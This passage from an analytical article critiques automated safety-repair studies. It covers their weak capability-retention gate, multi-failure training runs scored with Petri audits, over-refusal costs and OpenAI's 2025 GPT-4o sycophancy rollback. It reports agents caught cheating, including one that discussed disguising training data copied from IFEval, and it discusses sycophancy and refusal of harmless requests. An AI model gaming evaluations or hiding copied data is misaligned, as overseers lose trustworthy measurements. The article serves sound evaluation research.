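| 300 | 5.5 points | About 11 points |
| 500 | 4.3 points | About 8.6 points |

The researchers acknowledge this in an appendix, where they put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and write that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". That is accurate, but it is a much weaker claim than retention within a stated margin.

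Small samples are part of the reason, but the rule itself is also less sensitive than an ordinary test. Each score in the example has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points, and an ordinary test would flag any loss above 9.6 points. Requiring that the intervals not overlap in effect adds the two standard errors, which raises the threshold to nearly 14 points. A paired comparison would be more sensitive than either, because both models answer the same questions.

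Suppose that 15% of the answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The model has lost 10 points, and by the paired formula the standard error is √((0.20 − 0.01)/200), or 3.1 points. The interval for the change is −16 to −4. This is clear evidence of a loss, possibly a severe one, but the model would still pass the gate.

The more basic problem is that the gate reverses the burden of proof in a non-inferiority test. It accepts a model unless the data prove a very large loss, so a smaller test is easier to pass.

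#### What the gate let through

With the reported methods, MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten repairs, which is reassuring. But the study scored MMLU from the probabilities of the four answer letters, without a chat template, and Xhonneux and colleagues had criticized this kind of test two years earlier. GSM8K scores held steady or rose in seven repairs, but fell by 10.0 points in the repair for reward hacking and by 5.0 in the one for social bias.

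IFEval scores fell in all ten, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination). A 12-point loss is 24 more failures on 200 prompts. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores on 200 prompts is at most 5 points, so a 12-point loss is statistically significant whatever the original score was, but the gate passed it.

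Instruction-following scores fell after all ten repairs, which is more convincing than any one result. If the training had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The repairs used only five different models and the same prompts, so the results aren't fully independent, and ten falls by chance would be more likely than that. Even so, the results suggest that these repairs usually made the models worse at following instructions.

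The agents' search probably contributed to this. An agent earned nothing for keeping more ability than the gate required. When agents try about 150 methods and keep the best score among those that pass, the winner will often have given up ability to gain safety. About 63% of the proposed methods included something to protect general ability, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model, but they only had to protect enough of it to pass the gate.

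The retention questions need as much protection from the search as the safety benchmarks do. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though no confirmed case of cheating became a reported method. In ten of those 39, the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and one of these agents discussed how to describe its data so that it wouldn't look like a copy of IFEval. A model trained on such data could keep its IFEval score while losing the ability to follow other instructions.

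A better procedure would keep the quick gate for screening, then run a stricter test with many more questions on the ten winners. If 20% of answers flip, 200 questions give 80% power only for a margin of about 9 points. The same power for a 3-point margin takes about 1,700 questions. Running that many on ten models is little work compared with training and scoring 1,601 methods.

### Whether one repair worsened other failures

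The ten main repairs don't show whether fixing one failure causes others, because the researchers tested each repaired model only on the failure it was repaired for and on the three ability tests. A model repaired for sycophancy might have become more deceptive without anyone noticing.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore ran a second experiment on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, trying to reduce ten kinds of failure at once. The list differed somewhat from the first experiment's and included self-harm, child safety and misinformation. Petri scored each version of the model in 548 conversations. The experiment kept the gate for ability and added gates that rejected any version that became incoherent, showed more awareness of being tested, got significantly worse on any of the ten failures, or refused more harmless requests.

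Reducing one failure rarely made another much worse. On the 32B model, 116 of the 340 scored versions improved on all ten failures, and only two got significantly worse on any, but one failure, helping with harmful tasks, got slightly worse in 135 versions (40%). The best accepted version of each model improved on every failure, so one round of training can reduce all ten when the search scores them all. We can't conclude that a repair aimed at only one failure would leave the others no worse, because the agents here had every reason to avoid worsening any of them.

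Over-refusal was the main cost. It was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections for the 32B model and 84 of the 90 for the 72B model. These are the two most informative versions of the 32B model, with some of their results:

| | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring version, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score | 21.61 | 48.02 |
| Gap closed, help with harmful tasks | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Gap closed, deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
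| Gap closed, child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Over-refusal rating (1 is none, 10 is worst) | 1.047 | 1.871 |

The original model's over-refusal rating was 1.011. If the rejected version's increase came entirely from outright refusals of harmless requests, each raising a rating from 1 to 10, it would equal about 52 refusals in the 548 conversations. On the same assumption, the accepted version's increase would equal about two.

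Even the accepted version probably refuses more than the original did. Its interval starts at 1.024, exactly where the original's ends, so it only just passed. The difference of 0.036 is about 2.6 standard errors, calculated from the two published intervals. As with general ability, the search ended at the limit of what the gate allowed. This time the gate allowed a much smaller difference because the audit's ratings were more precise.

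The over-refusal rating was also limited because it came from the same adversarial conversations that tested for harm, with no separate set of harmless requests. If a version had started to refuse ordinary questions about medicine or chemistry, the rating might have missed it. Running XSTest and OR-Bench on the accepted versions would be a simple way to check.

In a last experiment, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against ten failures at once. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the early version reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment used the same gates for over-refusal and awareness of testing. The researchers caution that they measured only these ten failures, not the model's overall behaviour.

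### An update that passed its offline tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what happened in the article *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI's update, which was not adversarial training, combined several changes meant to make the model more helpful, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

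The case is relevant because OpenAI checked the model extensively before release. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the staff who talked to each new model before launch said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that could stop a release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because of the scores and the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

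The testers' unease was the only warning, and nobody had quantified it. An evaluator could have done so within a day. They would write 200 messages in which a user states a mistaken belief or a rash plan, send them to both models, and have people who don't know which model wrote which reply count how often each one simply agrees. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour even when the measured results look good.
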